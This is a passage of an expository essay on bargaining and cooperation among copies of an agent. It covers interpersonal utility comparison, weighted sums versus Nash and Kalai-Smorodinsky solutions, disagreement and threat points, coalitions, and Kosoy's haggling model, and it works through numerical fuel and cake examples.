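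The same difficulty can arise within one life. Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation, which is worth 5 to her, and police training, which is worth 3 by her present values. If she joins the police, her values will change, and the job will be worth 10 to her later self. If her present self has weight a and her later self has weight 1 − a, police training scores 3a + 10(1 − a), which is above 5 when a is below 5/7. But if we measured her later self's utilities on a scale half as large, the 10 would be a 5, and police training could not score above 5 whatever the weights.

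Pettigrew discusses Harsanyi's proposal for finding a common scale using what Harsanyi called empathetic preferences. Aneri imagines being her friend Ben with one outcome and being her friend Camille with another, and asks herself which she would prefer. By ranking gambles over such pairs of a person and an outcome, she can place Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale. This works only if she can accurately take up each friend's point of view. Pettigrew doubts that people can always do this even for their own later selves, and cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's view that someone without children cannot know what she would value as a parent.

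Copies have a much easier task because their shared function already compares positions, so they actually have the preferences that Harsanyi wanted people to imagine. A copy that doesn't know its room can tell that being copy 2 with one unit of fuel is exactly as good as being copy 1 with three. It needs to know how cold the other room is, but it doesn't have to imagine having a stranger's values.

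Once the copies know their positions, their choices no longer reveal the common scale. Copy 1's choices between gambles on its own future depend only on u(w, 1), and copy 2's only on u(w, 2), so the factor of 3 affects neither. A stranger in copy 2's place could exaggerate its need for fuel, and nobody could disprove this from its behaviour. But copy 1 can check copy 2's claim against its own values, because it knows how much it would value the fuel in the colder room.

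This advantage may fade if the copies live apart for long. Copy 2 might come to enjoy the cold, or to dread it more than copy 1 can imagine. They would then no longer share a utility function and would have to compare utilities as Aneri does.

One way to do this is the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to each party's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects that people could change how much ordinary things count for them just by imagining something extreme. In the fuel case, suppose the best outcomes the copies can think of are worth 10 to copy 1 and 18 to copy 2. After rescaling, a unit of fuel is worth 0.1 to copy 1 and about 0.17 to copy 2, so maximizing the sum gives copy 2 its six units. If copy 2 then imagines a holiday worth 40, a unit is worth only 0.075 to it after rescaling, and all the fuel goes to copy 1, even though fuel is as useful to copy 2 as before.

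Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in utility. After her values have changed, Aneri might judge that she values being an officer more than she did before, by the same amount that she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to place her earlier and later utilities on one scale, with a common unit and zero. For a fixed pair of copies, the common unit is enough. The zero matters when the choice affects what the parties will value, as Aneri's does, or who exists, as with the button that creates simulated copies.

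The comparison also doesn't always have to be exact. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) looks for an approach between assuming precise comparisons and assuming none. A rough comparison is enough in the fuel case, because maximizing the sum gives copy 2 six units whether a unit is worth 1.5 times or 30 times as much to it as to copy 1.

### One weighted sum or a bargaining solution?

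Oesterheld recommends a single impartially weighted sum partly because agents who favour themselves miss some available gains. Suppose each of two copies can either keep 1 unit or send 1.2 units to the other. If each weights its own payoff at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4, keeping scores 0.6 and sending scores 0.48. Both copies therefore keep and get 1, although both would have got 1.2 by sending.

Treutlein proves this for agents whose efforts add up, meaning that what one contributes doesn't depend on what the others do. If they all maximise the same weighted sum, with a positive weight for everyone, the outcome is efficient. When the trade-offs each agent faces change smoothly, using different weights makes the outcome inefficient.

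In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has ten units of a resource and Bob has five. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns for each person separately, so r units from either of them are worth √(2r) to Bob. If both pursue only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead spends one unit on Bob's goal and Bob moves one unit to hers, Alice still gets 10, while Bob gains about 1.41 from Alice's unit and loses only about 0.33 by moving his own. They can continue such exchanges until an extra unit from Alice would help Bob's goal as much as an extra unit from Bob. At the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, and Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85.

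The disagreement is about how to find the weights. One option is to normalise the utility functions, which puts them on a common scale, and add them up. Oesterheld rejects the version that sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Suppose one agent cares mainly about a state that is almost never attainable, while another sees every outcome as simply good or bad and can usually influence which kind occurs. Maximising the sum would favour the second agent nearly all the time, so the first would have little reason to take part. Oesterheld instead proposes weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He also mentions a normalisation that equalises the variance of the utility functions as a promising direction for research.

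Treutlein argues that equalising the variance has the same defect. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 to raise player 2's payoff by 3. Player 2 can either do nothing or take an action that lowers player 1's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. Both players' utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so the normalisation doesn't change their relative scale. The sum is highest when player 1 gives and player 2 does nothing, which leaves player 1 worse off by 1 than without a compromise.

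The example is not quite a fair test of normalisation, because player 2 cannot help player 1. As in the one-way transfer, no rule could make the compromise attractive to the party that gives. Treutlein's definition of a bargaining problem excludes such cases by assuming that everyone can gain.

An example from Oesterheld avoids this difficulty. Two agents will soon control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cakes. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 the reverse. Each agent will be able to press one of two buttons. One button gives that agent some cake, and the other gives 20% more cake to the other agent. Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, the flavours are equally likely, and the machine turns out to make vanilla.

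| Policy | Agent 1's payoff with vanilla | Agent 2's payoff with vanilla | Either agent's expected payoff before the flavour is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Maximise the sum with equal weights | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Double the weight of the agent who likes the flavour less | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both agents can gain here, but the equal-weight sum leaves agent 1 with nothing. Once agent 1 knows the flavour, it has good reason to prefer the third policy or no compromise. Before that, the equal-weight sum is best for both agents, and Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to it in advance.

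Treutlein replies to this kind of argument that even updateless agents need to expect a gain, judged by their initial beliefs. Equal weights pass this test before the flavour is known but fail it afterwards, so he and Oesterheld could both accept the test. In the fuel case, the sum passes at both times, because 4 is still better for copy 1 than the 0 it would get without an agreement.

Weighted sums also can't single out some efficient compromises, such as (5, 15) and (7.5, 7.5) in the fuel case. If copy 1 has a weight of 3 and copy 2 a weight of 1, every efficient division scores 30, including all four solutions. With slightly more weight on copy 2, the sum selects (4, 18), and with slightly less, it selects (10, 0). Oesterheld finds a similar problem when three players with different tastes share two flavours of cake. An exchange could make all three better off, but unless there is an exact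 tie, any weighted sum assigns each flavour to a single player, so at least one player gets no cake.

Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and working out the weights afterwards. He suggests the Nash solution as a possible focal point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Several sets of simple axioms support it. So do some models of negotiation in which two parties take turns making offers, with a small risk at each step that talks break down. As this risk approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein also thinks that agents who look for a reasonable rule are likely to find the ones economists have already found, though he presents this as a judgement about psychology, not a result of game theory.

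Exact copies have less need for a well-known rule, because whatever leads one copy to a rule should lead the other to the same rule. Adding up the values of their shared function is also a simpler candidate. The difficulty for Copy 1 is that it can predict this rule and would get 7.5 instead of 4 under a different one.

### Averaging geometrically over the people one might be

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of posts, offers a way to reach the Nash solution from the prior standpoint. It recommends techniques that maximise a geometric average, including Nash bargaining. The agent works out the expected utility of each person it might be, then takes the geometric average of these utilities instead of adding them. With two equally likely positions, this average is the square root of the product of the payoffs, measured from the disagreement point. In the fuel case it is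 highest for the Nash solution, at about 8.66, compared with 8.49 for the equal-weight sum, 8.39 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 7.5 for equal gains.

This method is attractive because it needs no common scale. If we triple copy 2's utilities, every geometric average grows by the same factor, √3, so the ranking stays the same. Garrabrant also shows that, with suitable units, the Nash solution maximises both the sum and the lowest payoff, two aims that usually conflict. If we measure copy 1's payoffs in units of 5 and copy 2's in units of 15, the Nash solution gives each copy exactly 1. No division then has a total above 2, and every other division gives one of the copies less than 1.

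For copies the first advantage matters less, since they already share a scale. The method also requires them to treat uncertainty about who they are differently from other uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two rooms an agent wakes in, and its copy will wake in the other. If the agent treats this as uncertainty about what will happen to it, it averages in the ordinary way and prefers (4, 18). After it wakes, but before it sees the door number, it is uncertain which copy it is, so it averages geometrically and prefers (5, 15). Its chances and payoffs haven't changed, and it has learned nothing unexpected. The agent can avoid this reversal by averaging geometrically over its future selves from the start, but then it gives up 1 unit of expected utility for a more equal result. Dislike of risk can't justify this, because the utilities already include it, so the agent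 would need another reason, such as fairness between the copies.

The copies may not have to choose between a high total and an equal division if they can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* criticises the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky ways of splitting tokens between Alice and Bob as inefficient, because Bob could take all the tokens and compensate Alice with money. In the fuel case, if the copies also own something that is worth the same to both, they can burn the fuel where it does the most good, for a total of 22, and divide this total as they like. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions would then all give each copy 11, which is also worth 11 to the agent before copying. But copy 2 would have to hand over something worth 7, and it may have nothing to pay with except fuel.

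## Who counts in the compromise, and what happens without one?

The bargaining solutions to the fuel case assumed that neither copy gets any fuel unless they agree. Suppose instead that copy 1 already holds all ten units. The disagreement point is then (10, 0), and since copy 1 can't do better than 10, bargaining changes nothing. For the same reason, the chooser in the transfer case keeps its unit under bargaining, which the egoist would not have wanted before copying.

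A claim to only part of the fuel also helps copy 1. Suppose that without an agreement it would keep f units and the rest would go to waste. The Nash solution now maximises

(10 − y − f) × 3y,

so copy 2 gets (10 − f)/2 units and copy 1 gets (10 + f)/2. If f is 4, the payoffs are (7, 9) instead of (5, 15). An agent that is equally likely to become either copy expects 8 from this division, down from 10. The equal-weight sum ignores the claim and still recommends (4, 18), which gives copy 1 no more than it could have had alone. If f is above 4, copy 1 does better by refusing the sum.

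### Equilibria and threats

The simplest disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, such as the outcome of the two-way gift where both copies keep. Treutlein finds this plausible because the parties would act this way if their choices were unconnected.

However, some games have several equilibria. In the prize case, if copy 1 would claim and copy 2 would yield anyway, the disagreement point is (1, 0) and the copies have nothing to bargain over. If both would randomise, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and each can gain 1/2 by agreeing to toss a shared coin.

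In 1953 Nash proposed a different disagreement point, called the threat point. Each party chooses in advance what it will do if there is no agreement, aiming to improve its share of the bargain. The threat point is the result of these choices when no party could improve its share by choosing differently.

For example, suppose that copy 1 holds all the fuel and copy 2 can destroy it, but would lose 6 by doing so. Copy 2 has no reason to destroy the fuel for its own sake, so the equilibrium is still (10, 0). But if copy 2 can commit itself to destroying the fuel unless they agree, the disagreement point becomes (0, −6). The Nash solution then maximises (10 − y)(3y + 6), which is highest at y = 4. The payoffs are (6, 12), so copy 2 gains 12 without having to destroy the fuel.

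The egoist before copying would welcome this threat, because it raises the average payoff from 5 to 9, but other threats would lower the average. Suppose copy 1 starts with four units and copy 2 with six, the division with the highest total. If copy 1 can destroy copy 2's fuel without any loss to itself, the disagreement point moves from (4, 18) to (4, 0), and the Nash solution moves from (4, 18) to (7, 9). The average falls from 11 to 8. The copy that can do harm benefits from threats, whether or not it has the greater need.

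A party can end up worse off under a threat-based compromise than with no compromise. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can get 4 each by cooperating, but the only Nash equilibrium gives each 3. Player 2 also has a harmful action that leaves player 1 with −3 or −4 and player 2 with 2. The Nash bargaining solution is (4, 4) if the disagreement point is the equilibrium, but (2.5, 4.75) if it is the threat point, (−3, 2). In the second case, player 1 gets less than the 3 it would have had at the equilibrium.

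Nash supported the threat point with axioms, one of which is that a party can't benefit from losing some of its options. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor rejects a similar axiom in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, using the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is worst for both. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If she gets a wheel, her opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time.

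Diffractor criticises the CoCo value, a bargaining solution for players who can pay each other. It sets the disagreement point by supposing that each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. A player who discovers a way to do $1,000 worth of harm to the other, at no cost to itself, can then demand $500 for not using it. Players therefore have a reason to invent worse ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever uses them.

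As a replacement, Diffractor suggests a correlated equilibrium. This is a way of coordinating choices, possibly through a shared random signal, that nobody would gain by abandoning alone. The shared coin in the prize case is an example. If an agreement did fail, no party would regret its disagreement strategy. But there are usually many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. In the prize case, they include the coin toss and the two rules that each always give the prize to one particular copy. With more than two parties, it is also unclear how much a group could get by itself, because this depends on whether the others fight each other or work together.

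One reader objected that the proposal dismisses threats too quickly. For an agent that follows UDT, the best policy might be to go straight in Chicken if there is no agreement, in which case its threat to do so would be sincere. The reader added that an equilibrium gives agents some incentive to change their preferences before the bargaining starts, to move the equilibrium in their favour.

### Disagreement without negotiation

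The same reader suggested using what actually happens when bargaining fails, but saw that nobody can observe this if the parties always agree. The problem is more basic for copies in separate rooms, because they never negotiate and so have no negotiations that could fail. Each copy acts on its beliefs about what the others do.

Oesterheld wants a compromise to give everyone the same expected gain, and he lists several situations from which we could measure that gain. In his donation game with twenty exact copies, each copy gets $38 if all cooperate.

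| What the compromise is compared with | A copy's payoff in that case | Its gain from the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | $5 | $33 |
| This copy defects, and so do its exact copies | $5 | $33 |
| The other nineteen cooperate without this copy | $43 | −$5 |

The first two comparisons agree only because the copies are exact. Suppose a copy thinks that each of the others will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the copy itself cooperates, and 0.5 if it defects. It then expects $34.20 from cooperating and $24 from defecting, so cooperating is better by $10.20. In the third comparison, the copy loses by taking part because the others can't withhold their gifts from it. If they could withhold them from a copy that stayed out, that copy would get only $5.

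Treutlein doubts that threats should matter to agents who never communicate, since none of them can issue one. He also thinks rational agents should not give in to coercion. However, he proves that the Nash solution based on the threat point is a dependency equilibrium, so some consistent beliefs would support it. He leaves the choice of a disagreement point open.

Copies whose positions give them the same powers don't need to settle how to choose the disagreement point. In the two-way gift, the Nash solution is (2, 2) for any disagreement point that treats the copies alike and leaves room for improvement, whether that point comes from an equilibrium or from mutual threats. The choice matters in cases like the fuel case, where one position comes with more fuel or a better way to destroy it.

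### Counting heads

Suppose now that neither room has any fuel without an agreement, but that two copies live in the colder room. They share a stove, so each of them gets 3 from every unit burned there. The Nash solution for three parties maximises

(10 − y) × 3y × 3y.

This would be highest at y = 6⅔, but the stove can burn only six units. Copy 1 therefore gets four units instead of five, and the payoff of each copy in the colder room rises from 15 to 18.

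We get the same result by treating the colder room as one party and squaring its gain. Solutions that raise some parties' gains to a higher power than others' are called asymmetric Nash solutions. Anbarci and Sun credit them to Harsanyi and Selten (1972). Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) studies them together with bargains that have several replicas of each party.

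Not all the rules depend on the number of copies. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives copy 1 a payoff of 6.25, and the equal-gains rule still gives it 7.5, because a second copy with the same payoff adds no new constraint. The equal-weight sum does depend on the number of copies, but the stove's limit keeps the result the same in this example. If a unit of fuel were worth only 0.9 to each copy in the colder room, maximizing the sum would give all the fuel to copy 1 when one copy lived in that room, but would give six units to the colder room when two did.

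If the number of copies on each side affects the compromise, copy 2 may gain by copying itself. Under the Nash solution, its payoff rises from 15 to 18 if it makes a duplicate that shares its stove. Copy 1 can respond by making a duplicate that shares its fuel. The Nash product is then (10 − y)² × (3y)², which is highest at the original y = 5, so neither gains from the effort of making duplicates.

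The advantage also disappears if each duplicate needs its own fuel. With one copy in the warmer room and two in colder ones, the Nash solution gives each 3⅓ units. The two cold copies get a combined payoff of 20, but copy 2 gets only 10, instead of the 15 it would get without a duplicate. An egoist would not make the duplicate if it expects to continue only as the original, or if it averages its successors' payoffs. It would if it adds those payoffs up.

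The copies could prevent such manipulation by counting each room once, however many copies it contains. But Oesterheld points out that an agent may then have little reason to join a compromise if another agent with the same goal has already joined. In the shared cold room, one copy's cooperation might secure the fuel for both, so the other would have no selfish reason to contribute.

He suggests making the gains proportional to the resources that each goal's supporters bring. In his example, a beggar and a millionaire have different preferences. If these count equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. Weighting by resources would solve this and remove the incentive to make duplicates without resources. But it would also give copy 2 no weight if copy 1 holds all the fuel, which is the result that made the disagreement point so important.

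Including more parties doesn't necessarily improve a compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, has published a set of notes on Oesterheld's proposal. According to CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, cooperation gives your goals only a share of other agents' attention, and this share shrinks as they have more goals to consider. The gains come from finding people you can help while giving up little and who can help you, so including them matters more than including everyone.

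### Fixing the weights in advance

Copy 2 gains nothing from a duplicate if the copies settled the weights before it made one. Oesterheld has another reason for settling them early. In his cake example, learning the flavour gave one agent a reason to back out of equal weights. He calls weights chosen before such news updateless weights, and he considers information that would shift them potentially harmful. (He doubts that such information would make much difference to cooperation across a vast universe, because nobody can learn enough about such a universe to shift the weights very far.)

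CLR illustrates the idea with two brothers who share a pizza. Ordinarily, each should get half. But suppose one brother is hungrier and likes pizza much more. If they had made an agreement before knowing which brother that would be, they would have agreed to give him the larger share. Under an updateless compromise, they should still divide the pizza that way now that they know.

The notes are sceptical about applying this to agents in distant places, partly because such agents may never have been in a truly neutral position. Most people have some idea whether their goals would benefit. Someone who commits because she expects to win can't treat her commitment as evidence that people who expect to lose will do the same.

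Exact copies that have observed nothing about their positions don't have this problem, since they all have the same expectations. But a slight hint about position is enough to create it. Suppose each copy in the fuel case can feel roughly how cold its room is. Copy 2 becomes 80% confident that it is in the colder room, and copy 1 becomes 80% confident that it is in the warmer one. Copy 2 expects 0.2(4) + 0.8(18) = 15.2 from the equal-weight sum, and copy 1 expects 0.8(4) + 0.2(18) = 6.8. The equal-gains rule would give each copy 7.5 for certain. Copy 1 therefore has a reason to prefer the equal-gains rule, and copy 2's preference for the sum is no longer good evidence that copy 1 will accept it.

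The copies also need to decide how early to fix the count that determines the weights. If an agent knows that the weights will depend on the number of copies tomorrow, it can duplicate itself tonight to increase its weight.

### Compromises that leave someone out

When there are more than two parties, some of them may do better by cooperating only with each other. Game theorists call such a group a coalition. The core is the set of achievable payoffs that give no coalition a reason to leave, because none can guarantee all its members more by breaking away.

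Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can be outside the core. In his example, each of three players would get 3 if all pursued their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can help each other, and they can also help player 3 without giving up much, but player 3 can do very little for them. The table shows three outcomes they could reach together.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
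| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 14.33 |
| Highest total | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

Players 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves 5 each, so they have no reason to accept the Nash solution. The first outcome is in the core. But an agent equally likely to end up in any of the three positions prefers the third outcome, which gives players 1 and 2 even more reason to leave.

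Oesterheld warns that excluding others from a compromise is evidence that others will exclude you. This may discourage copies that don't yet know their positions from excluding anyone. But it gives players 1 and 2 little reason to include player 3, because player 3 has little to withhold from them.

The outcome a coalition can guarantee its members depends on how the players outside it respond. Treutlein again considers games in which the players' contributions are added together. He assumes that outsiders never carry out threats, but may form coalitions and adopt any compromise that is Pareto efficient for their members. A coalition deciding whether to leave expects whichever of these responses is worst for it. He proves that the core is never empty under these assumptions.

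The result changes if the coalition expects the outsiders to play their part in a Nash equilibrium. In another of Treutlein's examples, the equilibrium gives the three players 5, 5 and 15. Player 3 gets 15 because players 1 and 2 benefit it by accident when they pursue their separate goals. If players 1 and 2 pursue a goal they have in common, they get 8 each and player 3 gets only 5. They will therefore leave any agreement that gives them both less than 8, and player 3 will leave any that gives it less than 15. No achievable outcome prevents both departures, so the core is empty. The outcome (6, 6, 17) is better for everyone than the equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 would abandon it to get 8 each.

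Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. He suggests setting each player's disagreement payoff to the most it could get alone if the others chose the efficient compromises that are worst for it. In the second example, this lowers player 3's disagreement payoff from 15 to 5, which is more realistic given what the other two can do.

This disagreement point doesn't ensure that the Nash solution is stable, although he presents it as one that leads to a stable solution. In the first example, the new disagreement point is also (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution remains (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and players 1 and 2 still do better by leaving. In the second, the Nash solution measured from (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can get 8 each. The proposal does guarantee that some outcome in the core gives everyone at least their disagreement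 payoff, but the players would need a different bargaining solution to find it.

### One defector among cooperators

A party can also benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. Wei Dai described a game with three players, two of whom follow timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT. You design the third player, and the other two learn its design. A host then draws two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows whom it faces. If both cooperate, they get 5 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

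Suppose you submit a player that follows CDT and therefore defects. Each TDT player is equally likely to face your player or the other TDT player, whose decision is linked to its own. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is ½(5) + ½(0) = 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. So both TDT players cooperate, and yours gets 6. If you submitted a third TDT player instead, all three would cooperate and yours would get 5.

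You therefore do best to submit the defector, even if you follow TDT yourself. This challenges the idea that a CDT agent would want to become more like a TDT or UDT agent. The cooperators keep cooperating as long as more than one fifth of their possible opponents are linked to them, because they get 5 from a linked opponent and could otherwise get 1. In the two-way gift, where the threshold is one half, a single defector among three players would make the other two indifferent.

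The TDT players could adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a defector. You would then get 1 for submitting a CDT player and 5 for submitting a TDT player, so you would submit a TDT player. But carrying out the policy would lower each TDT player's expected payoff from 2.5 to 1, so this is another threat that hurts whoever makes it. It also works only on someone who responds to incentives. If the defector arose from a random mutation, nobody chose it, so the cooperators would lose by punishing it and deter no one.

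A defender of cooperation can reply that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe its decision is linked to theirs, just as it benefits from cheating when nobody can catch it. This explains why the defector has an advantage, but the defector still has it. A copy that has changed by accident since the copying can get this advantage if the others can't tell, but an exact copy that wants to be the exception can't, because the others would defect with it.

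### Haggling

Kosoy developed a model in which cooperation comes from learning rather than from a prior agreement on a bargaining solution. Agents play the same game repeatedly. Each starts by trying for the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand. Once a coalition can secure what all its members currently demand, it fixes its strategy. The remaining agents keep lowering theirs until another coalition forms. Every agent ends up with at least what it could have guaranteed by itself.

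In a simplified version of the fuel case, a copy gets more if it lowers its demand more slowly. Copy 1 starts by demanding 10 and copy 2 by demanding 18, and each lowers its demand steadily towards 0. If they would reach 0 at the same time, they can first satisfy both demands at (6.25, 11.25), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If copy 2 would take twice as long to reach 0, they can first satisfy both demands at about (5.4, 13.8).

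In Kosoy's model, two agents that lower their demands at about the same speed reach an efficient outcome, and very similar agents in a symmetric game reach a symmetric one. Such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and in some versions of Chicken they take turns going straight. If two agents lower their demands at very different speeds, they may both defect. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops the model, claims that two-player games typically but not always lead to efficient outcomes. The argument is so far an informal sketch for a toy model.

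In a symmetric game with more than two agents, even identical agents can fail to reach an efficient outcome, as Kosoy acknowledged after first making a stronger claim. Several mutually exclusive coalitions may be possible, and chance can determine which one forms. Also, if two agents fix their strategy once their own demands are met, they have no reason to choose the strategy that would leave the most for the third.

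In Wei Dai's game, Kosoy expects three identical hagglers to cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect. An agent can therefore gain by being stubborn, but only if the others give way in time. Kosoy doesn't think any theory could identify a speed that is best in every case. In Chicken, any sensible agent swerves for a rock that can only go straight, so the rock does better than two ideal agents who have to take turns.
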